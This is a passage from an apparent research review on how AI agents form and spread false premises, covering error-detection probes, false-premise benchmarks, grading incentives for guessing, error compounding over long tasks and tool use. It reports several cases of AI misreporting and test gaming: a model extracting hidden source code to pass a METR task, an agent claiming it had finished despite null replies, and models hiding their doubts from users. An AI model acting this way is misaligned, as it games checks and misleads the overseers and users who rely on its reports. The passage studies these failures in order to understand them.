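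Subtracting the error direction worked better than the paper's summary suggests, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it sometimes solved. These percentages fit a test of about 15 problems, though, so the gain may amount to two problems. Phan and colleagues got a clearer improvement by altering their models' internal activity, but those models were recovering from simple planted errors, which are easier to correct than a model's own.

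Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but not cure it. The comparison is also a reason to doubt the word "awareness". A probe shows that researchers can predict errors from a model's activity, but the model may not use that information.

All of these problems are mathematical, and a miscalculation may leave different traces from a wrongly recalled fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something from its weights, not whether what it recalls is true. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two words often appear together is relying on a strong learned association, just as it would for a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues found that the activity behind such errors largely overlaps with the activity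 behind true answers, so the usual detectors don't work on them. The probes in *Believe It or Not* had the same problem and mostly classified implanted facts as true.

An internal signal should therefore be most useful when the backup agent has no stored figure and makes one up, and least useful when the agent has firmly learned the figure of 90 days from an outdated page.

### When the false premise comes from the user

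Most research on whether models question premises studies false statements supplied by the user rather than recalled by the model. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. With reasoning switched on, six models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. Reasoning helped somewhat, raising the share of false claims rejected from 55% to 67% for Qwen3 8B but only from 72% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

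The failure rate was 37 to 70% for the most insistent requests. These figures partly measure obedience, since a model that writes a one-sided article on demand may not accept the claim. But the reasoning traces suggest that models often have doubts that they leave out of their answers. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures by two open models and found that the trace expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In most of those, the model then made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim, and built a confident answer on them. In 43% of the failures, the model left out contrary evidence, presented the facts selectively or misrepresented them. Reasoning also made the models less likely to give a neutral reply. But the researchers read only failures, so their results don't show how often the same doubts lead a model to reject a claim.

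A model can detect some false premises only after it has recalled another fact. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 questions of this kind. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's 125 kg freestyle event at the first Olympics where the archer Zahra Nemati carried the flag. To spot the problem, a model must work out that these were the 2016 games and then recall that no Iranian won that event. Each question offered three plausible answers and "I do not know", which counted as correct.

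Shafiei and colleagues tested six models in February 2025, so the scores are of historical interest. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose "I do not know" for 46% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so for 23%. When the researchers asked why, most of these answers reflected ignorance. Claude identified a false premise in 23% of them and GPT-4o in 25%, if these percentages are shares of the "I do not know" answers, as they appear to be. Claude would then have recognised the falsehood in about 11% of all the questions and GPT-4o in about 6%. By abstaining, a model can keep a false premise out of a plan without noticing that it is false.

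Small models that run on a phone or laptop are a concern because often no other system checks their output. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. The model confidently invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Three other small models did so for 7 to 26%. An invented answer counted only if the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, so these figures leave out any answers invented with less confidence. That threshold is unlikely to have excluded many of the Apple model's inventions, because its stated confidence averaged about 99 on ordinary factual questions, whether it was right or wrong. On those ordinary questions, its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing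 right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47).

The text of the answers gave users little help in spotting confident errors either. A classifier using 15 visible features, including length, hedging and readability, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

Pandey and colleagues had more success with repetition. They asked the model the same question several times and had the system abstain if the answers disagreed. In this test, confident confabulation fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions the system still answered rose from 43% to 83%. The method takes several times as much computation and leaves more questions unanswered. It works well against inventions, which tend to change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday did. If the model has stored a false fact, it will repeat that fact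 each time, and the system will not abstain.

This is also why a model that is good at challenging users' claims may be poor at questioning the facts it recalls. If it has stored the right figure, it can compare that with a user's wrong one, just as it can with a planted error. It may still go along with the user, because its training has encouraged agreement or because it treats the request as an order, but better training could plausibly fix that. When the backup agent itself recalls 90 days, it has no second figure to compare and no one else's claim to dispute.

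The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. In the study of internet protocols by Lu and colleagues, the model was more than twice as likely to adopt its own false claims as false claims in the question. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models backtrack less readily on facts than on mathematics because a factual claim gives weaker signs of error. A bad equation may lead to an impossible result, but a plan that assumes a service keeps files for 60 days looks plausible even if the service keeps them for 90.

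### Does training reward guessing?

When the agent does have some sign that it is unsure, it may still have learned to ignore it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and takes away c points for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering gains

p − c(1 − p)

points on average, which is more than abstaining whenever p is greater than c/(1 + c). Most tests set c to zero, so any guess with the slightest chance of success is worth making. AA-Omniscience's net score sets c to 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold would be 75%.

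Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of grading for much of the guessing that remains after later training. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same argument and applies it to the companies too, since they also want good scores. It adds that guessing is sometimes worthwhile, because an attempt at new code may be useful even if it fails, but that an invented fact is never useful. Atmakuru and Goyal provide some direct evidence from training. When they rewarded models only for correct final answers, the models became less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was the right option.

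The best objection to changing incentives is that it can't help a model abstain on errors it can't detect. If a model can't distinguish a false fact from a true one, as the findings of Cheang and colleagues suggest, penalising wrong answers will make it more cautious in general, and it will withhold some correct answers too. Caution can also be misplaced. Apple's model readily answered questions about things that don't exist but refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts.

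Gemini 4 Argon's results are the strongest evidence against this reply, at least for short factual questions. If a model couldn't detect its errors, it would have to abstain almost at random, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would be close to its accuracy when answering every question. Argon got about 96% of its answers right while still answering about half the test, so it must have some usable signal of which answers are likely to be correct. But the test probably contains few popular misconceptions or recently outdated facts, which should be the hardest errors for a model to detect in its own answers.

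The scores don't show whether Google achieved this by training the model to abstain. Longer reasoning alone probably doesn't explain it, because across the firm's wider set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 40% more text per task than Gemini 4 Carbon, yet guessed far more often.

OpenAI's models show that the rate can also change quickly in either direction. On an older version of the questions, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company changes many things between two models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one change. To isolate the effect of penalising wrong answers, an experiment could train two copies of the same model, penalise wrong answers in only one, and count how many right answers that copy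 lost for each error it avoided.

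## How fast do errors build up as a task gets longer?

An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred does well on single questions, but it has many chances to go wrong in a task of several hundred steps. Whether it still succeeds depends on how many of its mistakes it repairs along the way.

### Compounding without repair

Let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right. If a task has n steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is 36.6% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. Setting pⁿ equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the agent can complete at that rate:

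H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula behind these figures and points out that it is usually taken as bad news about long tasks but can equally be read as good news. Improving from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

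The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself, and that its accuracy on each step is constant and independent of the other steps. Independence is a particularly poor assumption for stored facts, because the agent may repeat the same error in every step that uses a fact. Suppose a plan relies on one fact in 20 steps, and there is a 95% chance that the agent has it right. If the errors were independent, the agent would get all 20 steps right only 36% of the time. But if it recalls the same version each time, it will get all of them right 95% of the time and all of them wrong the other 5%.

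### Adding repair

A slightly richer model has two states, clean and contaminated. At each step, clean work becomes contaminated with chance e, and the agent repairs contaminated work with chance r. If cₜ is the chance of contamination after step t, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)cₜ + e(1 − cₜ),

because contaminated work is either left over from before or new. Starting from clean work, the solution is

cₜ = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ᵗ).

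The table shows the chance of contamination when e is 1%.

| Chance of repair per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If each step has a constant chance e of introducing an error and errors are never repaired, a long enough task will almost certainly be contaminated. If each step also has a constant chance r of repairing a contaminated run, the share of contaminated runs levels off at e/(e + r), however long the task. When e and r are both 1%, the share levels off at half.

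However, the formula gives the chance that the work is contaminated at a particular step, not the chance that it has ever been contaminated. With a 10% chance of repair at each step, 63% of runs still go wrong at some point in 100 steps, and each period of contamination lasts ten steps on average. The backup agent could delete the files during any one of those steps.

The model also uses the same chance of repair for every mistake. In practice, a typing error in a program may cause a crash within a step or two, so the agent will probably fix it quickly. But a false premise can have almost no chance of repair until something contradicts it, which for the backup agent happens on day 60. False premises therefore accumulate over a long task, unlike mistakes that soon cause a crash.

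A model can score high on individual steps even when most of its results are wrong. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updates its previous result correctly, even if that result was wrong. An agent that keeps a running total, makes a mistake at step 5 and then adds correctly up to step 100 is right on 99% of its steps, but 96 of its 100 totals are wrong. If it instead starts from a wrong stored figure, all 100 totals are wrong even though it adds correctly at every step.

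### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over a long task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or recall facts from training, since the prompt contained the whole list.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its average accuracy over those turns was therefore at most about 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

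The decline could be due to the growing length of the conversation or to the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote each model's earlier answers themselves, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate. But the more errors the history contained, the worse every model did, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue text in the manner in which it began, so a history full of mistakes makes more mistakes likely.

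Self-conditioning raises a model's error rate only after its first mistake, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely completed 15 turns without one. Suppose a model errs in 1% of steps until its first mistake and in 5% from then on. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no mistakes is 36.6%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore matters most for an agent that is trying to recover, because the agent has more mistakes to find.

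With thinking on, the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to aim for the right answer rather than continue the pattern. Another possible reason is that the models no longer had their thinking from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to their earlier answers. All the words and numbers were still in the conversation, so a model could do the task without relying on a corrupted total. Thinking afresh would help much less with a false fact in the model's weights.

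Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Telling models to check the previous total before each turn helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but they then ran out of context space and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, because it removed most of the old errors from the text it read. But this suits only tasks where the latest turns contain everything the model needs. It also makes new mistakes less likely without repairing old ones, so if the latest total is wrong, the model will carry on from it.

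Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and estimated that 20 to 48% resembled it, depending on the test. The estimate is loose because they counted failures such as overly long plans that followed from earlier errors, and it is hard to say which steps of such a plan are wrong.

### Which parts of a task fail

An overall success rate doesn't show which ability failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several abilities separately in a ledger of 400 records. For each record, Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to say so instead of giving the sum.

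In 20 runs, the model made no mistakes in 8,000 updates of the count. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4 to 0.5% per step, although the data don't exclude a modest rise. Its error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. The test's design caused some of this rise, since a code can't reappear after a gap of 300 steps until late in the ledger. Among codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it also mistook 1 of 3,860 new codes for repeats in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second.

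*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration of errors. As problems of seven kinds got longer, one or two types of mistake accounted for most of the decline in accuracy, while the rest hardly grew. In a puzzle that requires tracking a state through 50 actions, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. Both studies suggest that a longer task mainly makes it harder for a small model to find the right earlier item, even when each new step is no harder than the last.

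Errors also don't seem to start at a constant rate. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model did competition maths, more than 85% of its errors began in the first 30% of the reasoning trace, compared with the roughly 30% expected at a constant rate. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because failed traces tended to continue for a long time after the error, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the trace. In more than 20% of failures, at least one fresh continuation from just before the error reached the right answer, so the model could have avoided some of these mistakes without new information.

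Serval also measured repair directly. After about 100 steps, he added 10 to the count in the model's latest answer and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. It could have recounted the records but never did. In terms of the two-state model, the chance of repair was close to zero. When every later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

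The reminder worked because its source had the right number. Other additions to the prompt did harm. Irrelevant text before each step made the count go wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recover, although copying and adding showed no clear decline. A list of the codes seen so far, which should have helped, made the model somewhat better at recognising repeats but also broke the count in every run. Serval closely tested only one small model, with thinking turned off, so larger models may cope better with the extra text. But a reminder could equally well preserve a wrong number. If the backup agent puts "retention period: 90 days" at the top of every prompt, the model will see that false premise at every step.

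### Repeating an earlier answer

If an agent writes a false premise into its plan, notes and progress reports, the premise will appear in its context many times. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of repetition in *Pigeonholing*. They gave seven small open models a difficult multiple-choice science question, preceded by turns in which the model appeared to have already given the same wrong answer and the user had not objected. They then counted how many of the model's new wrong answers repeated the planted one.

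With three wrong options to choose from, about a third would match by chance. Across the models, the share that matched ranged from 45% to 87% after two planted answers, 65% to 94% after five, and 75% to 99% after ten. The planted answers were random wrong options, not mistakes the models were inclined to make, so a model's own mistakes might be even more persistent.

The models' answers also became more uniform. In 50 attempts at each question, Gemma 2 9B varied its answers considerably without planted errors, but gave the same answer every time after ten of them. This is a problem for methods that detect guesses by asking a question repeatedly. If every repeat starts from a context that contains the error, the answers may agree because the model is copying it, so these checks need to start from a context without the error.

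Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems also fell in larger models, by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the history contained wrong answers attributed to the model.

Nam and colleagues found that a model's normal accuracy on a question was only weakly related to its accuracy after seeing wrong answers, and the relationship generally weakened as the errors accumulated. They had expected errors to do more damage on harder questions, which is what Jia and Mu found when they altered single steps. One explanation for the difference is that a single altered step leaves the model free to work out the rest, while several identical answers without any objection establish a pattern to follow. Users also rarely ask the same question ten times without comment, and the model may treat the silence as approval.

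Training can reduce this effect. When a conversation contained mistakes attributed to the model, reinforcement learning on conversations with planted errors raised accuracy by 43% compared with the same training without planted errors. But it didn't reliably help models that were retrying questions they had got wrong themselves. Those models had to set aside their earlier answer and find a better one, and the training improved only the first ability.

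### What week-long tasks imply about recovery

The best agents now finish tasks that would take a person days, which seems hard to reconcile with compounding errors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works or how many steps it takes. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), of METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task the best models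 can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If a week-long task involves 1,000 steps in which a mistake would matter, an agent that makes errors in 1% of them and repairs none would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it could leave only about one error unrepaired in every 1,440 steps. So an agent that succeeds that often must either make very few mistakes or repair most of them.

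Models can achieve very low error rates on simple steps. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, with thinking, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time, which implies at most about one uncorrected error per 9,750 steps. But the model may have made other errors and fixed them in its trace, and the steps of a real project are far less uniform than additions. Recovering from errors therefore probably explains a good part of current agents' success.

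It can't be equally effective against every mistake, though. If each mistake had the same chance of repair at every step, success would level off as tasks got longer, but METR's tests find that it keeps falling. A plausible explanation is that agents repair most mistakes and never repair a few. If u is the share they never repair, the chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is

(1 − ue)ⁿ.

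An agent that made mistakes in 1% of steps and eventually repaired 93% of them would complete about half of its 1,000-step tasks. An agent that made mistakes in 0.07% of steps and repaired none would do equally well. A time horizon measures only the product of the unrepaired share u and the error rate e, so a longer horizon can't show whether a new model makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them. It is even less informative about false premises, which could make up most of the unrepaired mistakes even while u and e both fall.

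Success could also fall with length because longer tasks tend to be harder, and an older result suggests that differences in difficulty matter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which completed half of tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of tasks that take them 25 minutes. If errors came at a constant rate per minute of human work, GPT-5 would have completed 80% of 44-minute tasks. It therefore did worse on short tasks, relative to long ones, than compounding predicts. Recovery from errors could produce this pattern, but so could a mixture of tasks the model had the knowledge to do and tasks it didn't. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which also counts against a constant error rate per minute.

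The horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would not make the model without repair fit at a 1% error rate, because cutting the 1,000 steps to 435 would still leave a success rate of only about 1%.

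Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. For the task length that agents can complete with 80% success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the true length is 33 times shorter, the tolerable rate of unrepaired errors rises from 0.07% to 2.3% per step, and agents could complete tasks of that length with ordinary error rates and no recovery from errors. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR figures from a different index of capability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But it shows that the case that agents often recover from errors is much stronger for benchmark tasks than for companies' internal work.

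An agent can also pass some benchmark tasks without recovering from its errors. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An agent that does this can pass no matter how many false premises its reasoning contains.

Recovery should be most common where something in the task exposes mistakes, and the latest results fit this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A programmer's tests can reveal a wrong assumption within minutes, while a badly designed evaluation may run without any visible error. But developers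 can also train models more easily on tasks with automatic checks, so the gap may reflect worse judgement rather than less recovery from mistakes. Automatic checks also catch only the wrong assumptions they happen to test. If a backup service keeps files for only 30 days, a script that assumes 90 would still pass any test that restores them within the first 30.

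## Do tools correct an agent's false beliefs or turn them into actions?

If the backup agent opened the service's documentation, it would find that the service keeps deleted files for 30 days, not 90. But the agent also uses a tool to delete the files. The same tools can therefore correct a false belief or turn it into an action, depending on what the agent looks up and how it interprets the results.

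### Four routes from memory to action

An agent that recalls something false can pass it to a tool as an argument, such as a date or an identifier. The error can also narrow a search so that all the results concern the wrong thing, affect how the agent reads a result, or make a check seem unnecessary. The table gives an example of each for the backup agent, with an observation that would expose the error.

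| Route | What the backup agent might do | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying an argument | Schedules the restore for day 60 | The scheduling tool rejects the date and gives the last possible one |
| Narrowing a search | Searches for advice on "restoring files within the 90-day period" | The results of a search that leaves out the figure |
| Affecting how it reads a result | Sees "30 days" on a help page and assumes that this applies to a cheaper plan | The retention setting for its own account |
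| Making a check seem unnecessary | Deletes the files without opening the documentation | A deletion tool that shows the expiry date before it acts |

A tool's output can expose a false belief only if that output would have been different had the belief been true. The message "Deletion successful" does not meet this condition, and empty results often don't either.

### Invented arguments and ordinary-looking replies

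Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an agent that analysed data from a simulated factory. When a user asked about faults at the bonding station, the agent searched the database for a station called BOND-1. The station's real identifier was S4, so the query returned no rows. The agent concluded that the station had recorded no failures and reported that its quality was excellent, when it actually had the highest fault rate on the line that week.

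The empty result could have meant that the station was perfect or that it didn't exist. A list of the factory's stations would have shown whether it existed.

Chethan then ran a controlled test of Qwen3-32B on 72 ordinary questions about six simulated sites. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model made up 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%). It's less clear how many of these errors went unnoticed. According to the paper's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results, which the agent treated as "no data" or "no issues", and the other four caused database errors. But the results table lists 27 empty results in addition to the 31 invented identifiers. The text and the table both report only 14 correct queries.

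When the tools accepted only identifiers from the site's own list, all 72 queries were correct. Chethan's system also rejects an invalid identifier with an error message that lists the valid ones. After receiving this message, the agent replaced BOND-1 with S4. The message would not have appeared if BOND-1 had been right, but the empty result could have.

These identifiers belonged to invented sites, so the model was probably guessing rather than recalling them wrongly. A wrongly recalled identifier would enter the query in the same way but could be harder to catch. If it belonged to another real station, the query would return that station's records, which look much more normal than an empty table.

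In an earlier experiment, reported in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) added one of several kinds of faulty tool call to agents' partial trajectories on 200 tasks and measured how often the agents still completed the task. Across nine models, choosing the wrong tool lowered the completion rate by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while passing a wrong value to the right tool lowered it by 11.7 points. They found that agents often noticed a wrong tool and chose another, but tended to trust the result when they had passed a wrong value. This is probably because a wrong tool usually returns something irrelevant, while a wrong value can produce a good answer to a different question.

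According to the paper's text, most argument errors lowered completion by more than 12 points, but only 8 of the 27 results in its table show a drop that large. GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points from wrong values. The models are also old. Still, wrong values did more damage than wrong tools in eight of the nine models, and the exception, Llama 3.1 8B, lost only slightly more from wrong tools. Greater size gave little protection, as Qwen2.5 lost 13.6 points with 7 billion parameters and 13.0 with 72 billion.

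Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, provide evidence that bears more directly on stored knowledge. They gave nine models tasks in copies of four office services, with and without API documentation. One of the services, the file-sharing site Box, had introduced a feature called Hubs in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of most of the models. Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks that involved Hubs, but by only 3.4 points on other Box tasks.

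One task required Claude Haiku 4.5 to organise files in a hub. Without documentation, it tried to use Collections, a familiar feature, in place of the one it didn't know. It received null replies but still reported that it had finished. With documentation, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents. Across the Hub tasks, documentation may have helped mostly by supplying missing knowledge rather than correcting false beliefs.

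Recovery depended heavily on the kind of error. With documentation, agents still passed 54.8% of the runs in which a command failed to execute properly, and Pysklo and colleagues suggest that error messages helped them recover. Agents passed none of the runs in which they chose the wrong function of the service. A language model labeled the errors, so the percentages are approximate, but the contrast is consistent with agents mainly correcting errors that their tools report.

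### Early commitment in research agents

A deep-research agent answers a question by searching the web repeatedly and combining what it finds. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to identify a snooker match and add up the players' points. The clues included the pattern of high-scoring breaks, the period when the loser turned professional, and the month the referee became an international referee.

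The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking all the clues. It looked up the match, called it a strong candidate, and found that Zhao had turned professional in 2016. One clue gave the period in which the loser had turned professional, and the agent counted it as satisfied because 2016 fell within that period, even though Zhao had won. The agent then searched for the referee's history, failed to find the date it needed, and stayed with the match.

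The agent's searches kept returning information about the match it had already chosen, so more searches of this kind could not have found the right match. The agent had looked up the frame-by-frame scores and could have compared them with the required pattern of breaks.

Wang and colleagues studied 2,790 runs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into segments and marked those that introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. They found at least one such segment in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

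Errors appeared in 2.9% of search segments, compared with 60.5% of segments in which the agent chose between candidates or committed to an answer. Part of this difference comes from the definition of an error, which excluded failed searches and tentative guesses. If a false memory led an agent to search for the wrong match, the error might not count until the agent committed to that match.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, January 2026), an audit of six research agents, found a similar pattern of early errors. Most of its 100 tasks were selected because other agents had made many errors on them. The researchers looked for source errors, meaning unsupported claims or other mistakes on which later errors depended. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of source errors occurred in the first third of the run, compared with the 33% expected from an even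 spread. However, early errors are more likely to qualify as source errors because they have more later steps to influence.

The agents also showed what Zhan and colleagues call an anchor effect. They used much less of the material they retrieved later in a run and tended to neglect more of the useful evidence, even when the later material was more relevant to the question. They may have settled on an answer too early, or they may have already found most of what they needed.

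The same audit contains some of the best evidence that false claims don't usually spread into an agent's actions. In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2 to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier fabricated claim, which is a low rate for tasks chosen to provoke errors. It may be an underestimate, because the researchers could see only the steps the products displayed. Even a few such actions can also cause serious failures, since one wrong choice of match was enough to ruin the snooker task.

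### When tools correct memory

Tools can also stop a recall error at the first step of a multi-step question. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to name the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, the model assumed the city was London and answered "Tower of London". With web search, it got three empty results, refined its query, and identified the performer as Danko Jones, a band from Toronto. Another search gave the right castle, Casa Loma.

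This was typical of tasks that depend on finding information. Giving the model direct access to tools raised its score from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and from 4.0% to 10.5% on the multi-hop questions of MuSiQue. But tool access lowered its score from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer even with web access. These are differences of about 17 more correct answers on GAIA, 13 more on MuSiQue and 10 fewer on GPQA.

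Letting the model reason before it chose its tools also helped. It became more likely to identify a need for evidence and plan a series of searches, instead of stopping at the first plausible answer it recalled, as it often did without a reasoning trace. When the model delegated its searches to helper models, reasoning raised its GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%.

However, more reasoning cut the total number of tool calls by nearly half. On GPQA, calls fell from 72 to 5 while the score rose from 42.4% to 58.6%. The model seems to have become better at choosing when to use a tool, but it also made some new mistakes. It sometimes worked out an answer in its trace without consulting the tool it needed, wrote a search query to confirm what it already expected, or decided that a page was inaccessible without trying to open it.

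An agent that skips a check can still succeed by luck. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right priority for a support ticket depended on the number of characters in some text files. The agent set the priority to 2 without ever obtaining the counts. This happened to be correct, so a test of only the final value would not have detected the skipped check.

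Even when an agent checks, it may not accept the answer. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo et al., 2026) cites an older finding that ChatGPT kept its incorrect memory, often more than half the time, when given correct evidence. In mathematics, *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined errors in which a tool returned the right result but the model kept to its own wrong reasoning. These made up at least 15% of all errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

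### When a wrong result replaces a right memory

Recent agents often have the opposite problem. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that tools returned to 14 models. In web search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. They had also asked the models the same questions without tools, so they knew which answers each model could already produce.

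On average, the models adopted the false search answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time when they had answered the question correctly without tools. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. On calculations they could get right on their own, the models adopted false output from a code tool 33.5% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave up 33.3 to 40.0% of their correct answers on a smaller set of search questions.

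This was a hard test because each question had one fixed false answer, so an agent that searched again could find the same falsehood. Real web pages are more likely to disagree. But some of the false answers were absurd. In 12.6% of cases, the models adopted an answer that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

Sometimes a model questioned the tool's result in its reasoning trace, and even stated the correct answer there, but then gave the user the false one. The models rarely warned users of the conflict. Although the false premise came from a tool, the effect on the user was the same as in silent contamination, because the answer didn't mention the model's doubt.

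Other evidence suggests that agents resist wrong tool results more often when they can check them. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that used tools to analyse images and could compare the tool's output with the image. When an agent's first judgement was right and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

Trusting a tool over memory isn't a fault in itself, since an agent must do so if the tool is to correct a false belief. Suppose an agent follows the tool in a share d of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. If m is the share of all questions where only the tool is right, and n the share where only memory is right, the tool changes the agent's accuracy by

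d(m − n).

A good search engine therefore helps even a credulous agent if m is larger than n. This may be why tools helped Qwen3-8B on GAIA and MuSiQue but not on GPQA. In one case that Żywot and colleagues describe, the model recalled an identifier correctly, but a search returned a different one, and the code tool then used the wrong identifier in a calculation.

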